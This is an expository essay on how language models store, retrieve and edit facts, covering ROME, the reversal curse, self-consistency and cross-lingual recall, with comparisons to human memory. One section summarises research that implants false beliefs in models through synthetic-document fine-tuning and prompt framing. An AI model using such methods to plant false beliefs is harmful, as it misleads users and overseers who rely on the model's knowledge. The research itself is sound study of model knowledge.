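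Nanda's objection is much weaker against the banana experiment. Kamath and colleagues found their features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features without replacing any part of the model. The concordance and discordance heads and the weights that the researchers analysed are all part of Claude itself. They also made their changes in Claude and observed its answers. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a stand-in to study the same model, also treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses and consider effects on the original model's output the most important check.

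Some of the problem remains, because the features capture only part of the activations and the researchers chose their labels. This matters most for the finding that Claude did not seem to retrieve "yellow" first, since a retrieval step could be in the part that the features miss. When Kamath and colleagues returned to the question about the Second World War, they traced the answer back to features for correct answers, but gaps in the graph kept them from seeing in detail how the model computed those features. Claude may also use more than one process at once. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they investigated. The evidence that the heads influence the answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that retrieval plays no part.

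### Does Claude have stored knowledge of bananas?

Even if Claude never retrieves "yellow" when it checks the statement, its weights must still store knowledge about the colour of bananas. The heads respond differently to yellow and red only because the model learned in training that yellow goes with bananas. Similarly, a person who rejects "Bananas are hills" without recalling any fact about bananas still knows what they are like.

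The association between "banana" and "yellow" could be in the weights of the heads themselves, like the number m(yellow, banana) in the invented example. In that case the model might be able to use it only for checking. Alternatively, earlier layers could add information about typical properties, including something related to yellow, to the vector at "banana". A concordance head, which favours similar information, could then detect the overlap with the word "yellow".

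The second possibility is close to what the researchers originally expected, though the model might never represent "yellow" as the answer to a question. Kamath and colleagues describe the features that the heads copy from "banana" as related to attributes, which fits this possibility. But they also say they don't know exactly what information the heads use to produce their verdicts, so the experiment can't show where the association is stored.

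The two kinds of head also don't imply that there are two separate records of what bananas are like. Concordance and discordance heads could respond in opposite ways to a single record, just as a heating and cooling system can use a single thermometer, with one switch that responds to low temperatures and another that responds to high ones.

The banana example can't test the single-store assumption either, because it includes yes-or-no questions but not the open question "What colour is a banana?" Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude produces an answer, but their example was the capital of Texas. Without both kinds of question about the same fact, we can't tell whether the model uses the same stored association to say "yellow" and "Yes".

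### How the press described the experiment

MIT Technology Review covered the experiment in January 2026 and reported that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. This resembles the researchers' general view of computing and checking, but their banana example compared how Claude accepts a true statement with how it rejects a false one. Claude didn't have to name a colour in either case. The researchers call their account of the heads a "preliminary conclusion" and say that more work is needed to find out which properties the heads can check.

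The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, a short report on the magazine article, repeats the claim in a stronger form, adding that the mechanisms "aren't connected to each other". Kamath and colleagues did not show this. All of a model's attention heads use the same residual stream, so even distinct mechanisms can share information.

Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, told MIT Technology Review that a model giving contradictory answers is like a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best food on page 17. He said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" His comparison is a good reason not to assume that one settled opinion lies behind everything a model writes.

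The comparison with a book is less convincing as a description of how Claude handles the banana questions. An editor can change page 5 of a book without affecting page 17, but when the researchers changed yellow to red, both kinds of head responded. The same heads also helped to check sums. The comparison would fit better if someone could change Claude's answer to "What colour is a banana?" without changing its answer to "Is a banana yellow?"

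## Where a model looks up a fact, and what happens when the fact is edited

Claude may be able to check that a banana is yellow without producing the word "yellow" itself. But to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model must supply "Seattle", which appears nowhere in the text. The best evidence that models retrieve facts comes from sentences like this one. Researchers have traced how small models complete them, then changed the weights so that a model gives a different answer from then on. Most of the tracing dates from 2020 to 2023. Later work supports its broad outline of retrieval, but not the idea that each fact has one known location.

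### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. They gave each model about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, and found that retrieval typically takes three steps. Applied to the Space Needle, these are:

1. Early layers add information about the Space Needle to the vector at "Needle", the end of the name.
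2. Attention heads carry information about what the sentence asks for, here a city, to the final position.
3. Attention heads in later layers pick out the city from the vector at "Needle" and copy it to the final position.

The researchers examined what the vector at the end of a name contains by converting it into a ranking of words, as if it were the model's final vector. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Removing the early feed-forward updates cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

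The researchers then blocked attention from the final position to the name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35–45% and had the most effect in earlier layers, so information about the question seems to reach the final position before information about the subject. In 68% of the sentences, at least one attention update pointed most strongly to the word that the model then produced. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

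A team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, handles the narrower task of recalling whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The model's first two layers combine the parts of a name, and the feed-forward updates in the next five look up the sport. By layer 6, a probe at the end of the name could identify the sport with about 90% accuracy. The probe was still fairly accurate when the model read a name by itself, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even when no one asks for it.

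Under the single-store assumption, we would expect a lookup that doesn't depend on the question, because its result could serve many questions. A similar lookup could supply the information that Claude's concordance and discordance heads use to check the colour of a banana. But the team tested only one kind of question, about three sports, and chose athletes whose sport the model already knew. They did not test whether a yes-or-no question about the same athlete uses the same lookup.

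### Feed-forward layers as a memory

A feed-forward layer can look things up because of the way it combines its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write its output for a vector x, with constant terms left out, as

FF(x) = Σ f(x · k(i)) · v(i), summed over all pairs i in the layer

Each k(i) is a key, a list of weights that detects a pattern in x. Each v(i) is a value, a list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. If x closely matches a key, the layer adds a large amount of the corresponding value. The function f turns negative results into zero, so the layer adds none of the value if x doesn't match.

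The model the researchers examined had 16 layers with 4,096 pairs in each. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the passages of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

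The information retrieved from this memory is usually a blend of hundreds of small contributions rather than the content of a single pair, and one pair can contribute to many different answers. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's output was not the top-ranked word of any single pair.

Models store facts in attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. In the 2023 experiments, Geva and colleagues looked at cases where an attention update had picked out the answer. The weights of an attention head themselves linked the subject to the answer in 30% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39% for GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-style models, but that Alibaba's Qwen models concentrate facts more in attention.

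### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

To find out which activations matter for a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. They run the model on the same sentence three times:

- In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers record its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses information about the subject.
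- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one recorded activation, at one position and layer.

If P is the probability that the model gives to "Seattle", the effect of that activation is

effect = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the end of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, restoring feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention updates recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

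They tested this by changing the weights of one such layer, using a method they call ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the layer's second table of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. Here a key is the combined activity of all the layer's pattern detectors, rather than a single detector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first record the key k* that the layer computes at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over many short openings. They then search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally, they change the table so that k* produces v*:

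new W = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first bracket is the difference between the new and old values. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. It is included so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that keys have two numbers, that C makes no difference, and that the three numbers in a value are pushes towards Seattle, London and Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), with the value (5, 0, 0), and the key for Big Ben is (0, 1), with the value (0, 5, 0). To change the Space Needle's value to (0, 0, 5), the edit adds (−5, 0, 5) to the output for its key. Big Ben's value stays the same because the two keys are perpendicular. But a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 of the change, so its push towards Paris rises by 3 and its push towards Seattle falls by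 3. An edit to one subject can therefore also change the output for similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME on 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96.4% of reworded sentences. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the new fact, scored only 40.4% on that test. The edits also affected longer passages the model wrote. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark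 in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits to 652 facts in GPT-J did not work best at the layers where causal tracing located them, as they should if tracing finds where the weights store a fact. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits that model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed to that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME was highly effective at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere.

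Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but it doesn't show that the old fact was stored there. Causal tracing is still useful evidence about which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence.

This makes it hard to use edits to test the single-store assumption. If an edited model says that the Space Needle is in Paris but still gives its time zone as Seattle's, it may have stored the two facts separately all along. Or it may have had one record of the location, which the edit overrode for one question but not the other.

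### Facts that should change together

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits reach the facts that follow from them. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The researchers used only edits that had worked and related questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. These are some of their results for ROME on GPT-2:

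| What the model should do after an edit | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept what logically follows | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 26.5% |
| Combine the edit with facts about the new sibling | Carminowe's profession is a profession of one of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Apply the edit to a description of the same person | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
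| Leave unrelated facts alone | Prince's mother is the same person as before | 37.6% |

Edits almost always carried over to other names for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson. But average accuracy across all the tests was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and method.

These failures are weak evidence that the model stores the related facts separately. If it did, it should mostly have kept giving its old answers. When the researchers examined failures after ROME edits in three models, they found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. The last row of the table also suggests that the edits damaged other knowledge about the subject.

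The models could do some reasoning about the new facts. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, Meta's LLaMA scored 29 points higher than it did with ROME.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) explains why a model can state a new fact without being able to use it. One example is a person who becomes a citizen of Japan. After fine-tuning, a model can name her new country. But when asked for the head of state of her country of citizenship, it may name the leader of her old country if it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

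To answer correctly, the model needs to represent Japan internally when it reads the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". Later layers can then use that representation to find the head of state. Shi compared the model's activations at such phrases with its activations when it reads about the old and new answers. The activations at the phrases were closer to the new answer in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. Fine-tuning had mainly taught the model to output the new word near the end of its processing.

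Shi then also trained the activations at the phrase to match the model's own activations when it reads the new answer in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". With this addition, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of 213 two-step questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model answered only 54% correctly on the same chains of questions with the facts it already knew. The new training also did less damage to other facts. The model still answered 92% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 83% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions of the same kind about other people and things, such as someone else's citizenship, it kept only 66% of its correct answers, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

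*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a related problem with ROME. If the model retrieves the country in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the head of state. Writing the same edit into several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points, but made the edits less specific and the text less natural.

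A fact that a model learns from ordinary fine-tuning can be like one of the cards in the imaginary machine that answers questions about bananas, useful for one question and little else. But this limit comes from how the researchers wrote the fact into the model. With Shi's method, a model can use one new fact for both kinds of question, so the failures of earlier edits are little evidence of how models store the facts they learn in their original training.

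### Whether models use and defend implanted facts

An edited model might also give the new answer but abandon it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose judging how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by whether it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the same way as things it already believes.

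They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F. The researchers compared three methods:

- They put a persuasive statement of the fact in the prompt, choosing the best of 20 versions.
- They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

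To test whether the model used the false baking temperature, researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had the false temperature in the prompt or had learned it from documents generally used it. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but not the rest.

The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The models that had learned the fact from documents usually still treated it as true, while those that had it only in the prompt often did not. Longer reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-32B, which the researchers had also trained on documents. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common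 advice, but it still chose 450°F.

The results were weaker for facts that contradict basic science or history. A model trained on documents about gravity following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly said the law was false. The old knowledge had evidently survived alongside the new, and the type of question determined which the model used. This contradicts the single-store assumption, at least for facts that researchers add to a finished model.

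Probes gave similar results. In a smaller Llama model, probes trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements succeeded for most of the falsehoods, but failed for all the events dated after the model's training data ends and for three of the five false but believable events from before then. Slocum and colleagues point out that a difference in representation does not prove disbelief, since it could reflect the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

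The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which used only single sentences, while the documents described a whole world in which the fact was true. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that models can do more with a fact after varied training than after training on one repeated sentence.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger showed that a model can treat a fact as its own knowledge without storing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact. They then put new false facts in the prompt and counted the answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the share rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model was easier to argue out of a new fact than a model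 trained on documents about that fact.

The new facts appeared only in the prompt, so they were not stored in the weights. A model that applies a fact in many different tasks may use one representation of it for all of them, but that representation doesn't have to last beyond the conversation.

### When people learn that a fact has changed

People do not update everything at once either. Someone who knows that a friend has moved from Paris to Tokyo might still call in the afternoon, when it is late at night in Japan. They could work out the time difference if asked, just as the students in Holyoak and Glass's experiment knew the counterexamples they had overlooked. Stopping to think helps because it brings the new city to mind. Writing out the intermediate step should help a model in a similar way, because the model can then read "Japan" in the text like any other word.

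However, people and models learn very differently. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), a review of memory in brains and models, describes neurons in the human temporal lobe that begin to respond to a new pairing of a person and a place, sometimes after very few exposures. According to an influential theory, the brain learns new events quickly and integrates them into general knowledge more slowly. Most language models have no equivalent of this gradual transfer. A model can use a fact in its prompt immediately, but the fact does not change the weights, and a lasting change requires training or an edit.

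People also usually remember something about the change. A person who learns that a friend has moved from Paris still knows that the friend used to live there, and may remember who told them about the move. They can use this to judge whether the news is reliable and which of their other beliefs are out of date. ROME gives a model a new answer without any such history. Fine-tuning on documents is closer to human learning, because the documents can explain why the fact is true and what follows from it, but the model still has no personal memory of reading them.

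Edits are also hard to compare directly between models and people, because nobody has made a precise and lasting change to a single association in a human brain. Salehjahromi and colleagues report only partial success in rodents. They suggest using experiments on models to develop ideas about human memory, such as the idea that an old association becomes active first and then competes with the new one. If it does, people who recently learned that a fact has changed should sometimes give the old answer, or take longer to give the new one.

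## Asking for the same fact in different ways

Researchers can test the single-store assumption without the problems of editing a model's weights by asking the model about the same fact in several ways and checking whether the answers agree. They have reversed questions, asked models to judge answers instead of producing them, and changed the wording or the language. People aren't perfectly consistent on such tests either, so the comparison depends on how large the inconsistencies are and what causes them.

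### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the people, and always after it for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 phrasings, all in the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

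The researchers then asked new questions in both directions. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3. For the last column, they put the statement in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

| Order of the statement | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse question, statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
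| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The 50.0% is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to match word for word than a name. On reverse questions, the model did no better than guessing. When it read a description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

To see whether the same thing happens with real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it the parent's name from each of these pairs and asked for a child. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each, so it failed to reverse two-thirds of the facts it could state. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son.

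Berglund and colleagues treat this second result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals. But Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why learning one direction need not strengthen the other

A model in training reads "A is B" from left to right, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make B more probable after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Nothing in the adjustment depends on predicting A from B, so it has no reason to add information about A to the representation of B. In symbols, the training raises

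P(B | "A is")

but the reverse question depends on

P(A | "B is").

These are probabilities for two different texts, and raising one does not have to raise the other. ROME's edits have the same limitation.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this mathematically. In its analysis, one block of a table of weights holds the forward facts, and a second block would have to hold the reverse ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero. The right answer to a reverse question then scores no higher than a wrong one, which matches the GPT-3 result.

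When the prompt contains the statement, an attention head can presumably find the description and copy the name next to it, so the model can answer without having stored the fact in either direction.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, reversing "Bananas are yellow" gives a question such as "Which fruit is yellow?", and "lemons" is an equally good answer. The test with invented people avoids this problem because each description fits only one person.

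### What newer models and training methods have changed

One remedy, tested by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, is to train on every text twice, once in the normal order and once backwards with names kept intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare even in a collection as large as the internet.

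Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used this method on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, which then correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. When they never hid the name at the start of the sentence, accuracy was 0%. The model learned the reverse direction only when its training included producing the name from the description, so it seems to have learned a second association rather than a way to use the first one in reverse.

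Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's activations when it answered forward and reverse questions about the same fact. The two differed about as much as activations for unrelated facts, which they interpret as a sign of two separate entries. This evidence is weaker because they measured the activations just before the model answered, when it was preparing to output two different names. A single record in the weights could also produce that difference.

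In large recent models, the gap is much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first show at the Boardwalk club. They first checked whether a model could complete the fact when given the original passage up to that point. Among facts that passed this check, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. GPT-5's training data may include more of these facts in both orders, so the smaller gap does not show that it stores facts differently from GPT-3.

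When the questions were multiple choice, the models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But if "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check it using the forward fact, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, if the model lists several bands and checks each one.

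### How people recall pairs in both directions

To study directional recall, psychologists ask people to learn pairs of unrelated words, such as "table–river", then show them one word from each pair and ask for the other. People usually recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. In 2002 Michael Kahana found that success in one direction also strongly predicted success in the other for the same pair, as we would expect if each pair forms a single two-way association.

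Order matters more for longer sequences. Berglund and colleagues mention that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and that forward and backward recall of lists may depend on different mechanisms. But they know of no human result as stark as the one for GPT-3.

People and models may differ here partly because they learn under different conditions. Someone who studies "table–river" sees both words together and can rehearse them in either order, which is closer to a model having the fact in its prompt than to a model in training. Even so, when a fact appears in only one order, people learn something about the reverse, while GPT-3 learned nothing measurable. That is a difference in kind, but when GPT-5 answers questions about facts in Wikipedia, its difference from people looks more like one of degree.

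### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often models contradict themselves like this. For trivia questions, they asked a model for one correct answer and one misleading one. Asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, a model might give "Walter" as correct and "John" as misleading. In a separate query, they presented both answers in random order and asked which was right. The model was consistent if it chose the answer it had given as correct. They randomised the order because a model that tended to pick the first option could otherwise look consistent by accident. Random guessing would score 50%.

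GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of the trivia questions. Its average over five kinds of task was 75.8%, but its lowest scores came from tasks that depend little on stored facts. It scored 62% when it had to change one number in a calculation to reach a new total, and 52% when it had to stay in character while writing something the character would oppose. The average is a poor measure of how consistently GPT-4 answers factual questions. A high consistency score also does not mean the answers are true, because a model can repeatedly choose the same wrong one.

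Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own consistent answers, which raised its average consistency from 60% to over 90%. Higher consistency makes the model more useful, but training could produce it by making two separate records of the same fact agree.

Some researchers compare probabilities instead of answers, and expect a model to be likely to produce the answers it judges correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) objects that the probability of producing an answer also depends on how common its wording is. A question may have several correct answers, too. For example, seven elements are correct answers to "What's an example of a noble gas?" If a model divided its probability equally among them, each would get about 14%, although the model should be almost certain that each is correct.

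Models also learn to judge whether an answer is right before they can give it themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this by fine-tuning eight open models on statements of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Later training on unrelated facts damaged the models' ability to judge answers less than their ability to give them. When the researchers trained the models on a changed answer to a fact, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to judge them.

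This could mean that the models have separate records for producing and judging answers, but a single set of associations could have the same effect. Suppose a model's association between the disease and the old cure has a strength of 3, and its association with the new cure has a strength of 5. If the model produces the strongest answer and accepts any answer with a strength above 2, it will name the new cure and accept both. This would also explain why judging comes first in training, since an association can pass 2 before it becomes the strongest. Accepting both answers is also consistent here, because a disease can have two cures.

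Davidson and colleagues found related patterns in larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer much more easily than a score. In a test with music charts, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. Accepting such a song was still a mistake, because only one song can hold a position in a given week.

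### The Moses illusion

People also recognise many answers they cannot recall. A person who has forgotten a teacher's name may pick it out of a list at once. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failure to recall a fact to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

The reverse also happens, when people can produce the right answer but fail to reject a wrong one. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the Ark was Noah's. This effect, now known as the Moses illusion, depends on the wrong name being similar to the right one. People rarely miss the mistake if the question mentions Richard Nixon instead. They are also more likely to notice it when the sentence emphasises the name, as in "It was Moses who took two of each kind".

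So a person can remember the story clearly and still give inconsistent answers, because the question draws attention to the number of animals and "Moses" fits well enough to go unnoticed. The comparison with ChatGPT's mistake about 7 + 8 is not exact, since ChatGPT was asked directly whether the answer was right. But GPT-4 rarely made this kind of mistake on trivia questions. In producing and judging answers about stored facts, people and models seem to differ only in degree.

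### Defining a concept and applying it

Larger inconsistencies appear when models have to apply what they can state. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways.

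"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting a concept or not, write their own examples and edit existing ones. The "Potemkin rate", which measures failures on these tasks when the model's definition was correct, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them.

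The researchers doubled only the classification error rate, which makes a rate of 1 equal to guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of examples and failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are, but it mistakenly halves all three figures. Its stronger objections are that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, and that the study had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes.

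The researchers also asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, did so 1.5% of the time (the paper's scores are double these rates). Frequent self-contradiction is therefore not common to all language models.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test with newer models, using 400 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the puzzles in their usual form. The researchers then set five more tasks for each puzzle, such as writing a program for the rule, spotting wrong examples and working backwards from a result. The five models they tested passed all five tasks for only 21–58% of puzzles. Some of this drop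 comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time.

Beger and colleagues report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. However, a wrong answer always contradicts a correct rule, so this adds little to the finding that the models get some tasks wrong. Each task also began in a new conversation, where the model had to work out the rule again.

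Their most useful result for the single-store assumption comes from 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it repeated the five different tasks, and in 20.2% when it did a single kind of task five times. Changing the task made only a small difference, which means much of the apparent inconsistency was ordinary unreliability.

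The Potemkin results are weak evidence about how models store facts, because writing a rhyme requires knowing how words sound as well as what a rhyme is. Similarly, a person who can define a fugue may be unable to compose one. Models may differ greatly from people, but we can't tell whether they differ in kind without a human comparison group.

### Changing the wording

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions. They set the models to answer without any random choice between tokens, so that only the wording could change the result. These are their results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

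| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Average accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, because GPT-4.1 gained about as many correct answers as it lost, but the results for individual questions were much less stable. The 30% for SimpleQA includes questions that the model answered wrongly in one wording and declined to answer in another, so it is higher than the share of facts that the model knew in only one wording. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, since human reviewers agreed that only 92–98% of them asked exactly the same thing.

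Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, but they tested whether one style of question was easier overall. Faghih and colleagues counted changes to individual answers, so the two results are compatible. A small effect can change an answer. If the right answer has a probability of 51% in one wording and 49% in another, and only one other answer is possible, the model will answer correctly the first time and wrongly the second. A single weak record could produce this pattern.

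Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. What people can recall also depends on how a question is asked, and an extra clue can bring back a name they could not recall a moment earlier. Faghih and colleagues did not test people, so we can't say how much more sensitive to wording the models are, but nothing in their results suggests that the difference is one of kind rather than degree.

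### Changing the language

A stricter test is to ask about a fact in a language in which the model has probably never read it. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) chose facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, then translated questions about them into the other 11. The eight models they tested often failed to answer the translated questions correctly, even when they could answer well in the original language.

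A model that fails to give a fact in one language may still contain it. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) examined 2,619 questions in 17 languages. Models tended to be consistent across languages on facts for which they could translate the name of the subject or the answer. According to *PolyFact* (2026), studies of models' internal processes suggest that some failures occur when a model does not connect a question to a representation shared between languages, and others when it reaches that representation but cannot turn it into the right words.

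Part of the gap between models' scores in different languages also comes from wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares models' scores on multiple-choice tests in English and Spanish. When the researchers gave each option credit for its best paraphrase, the scores in the two languages moved closer together, including for models with up to 120 billion weights.

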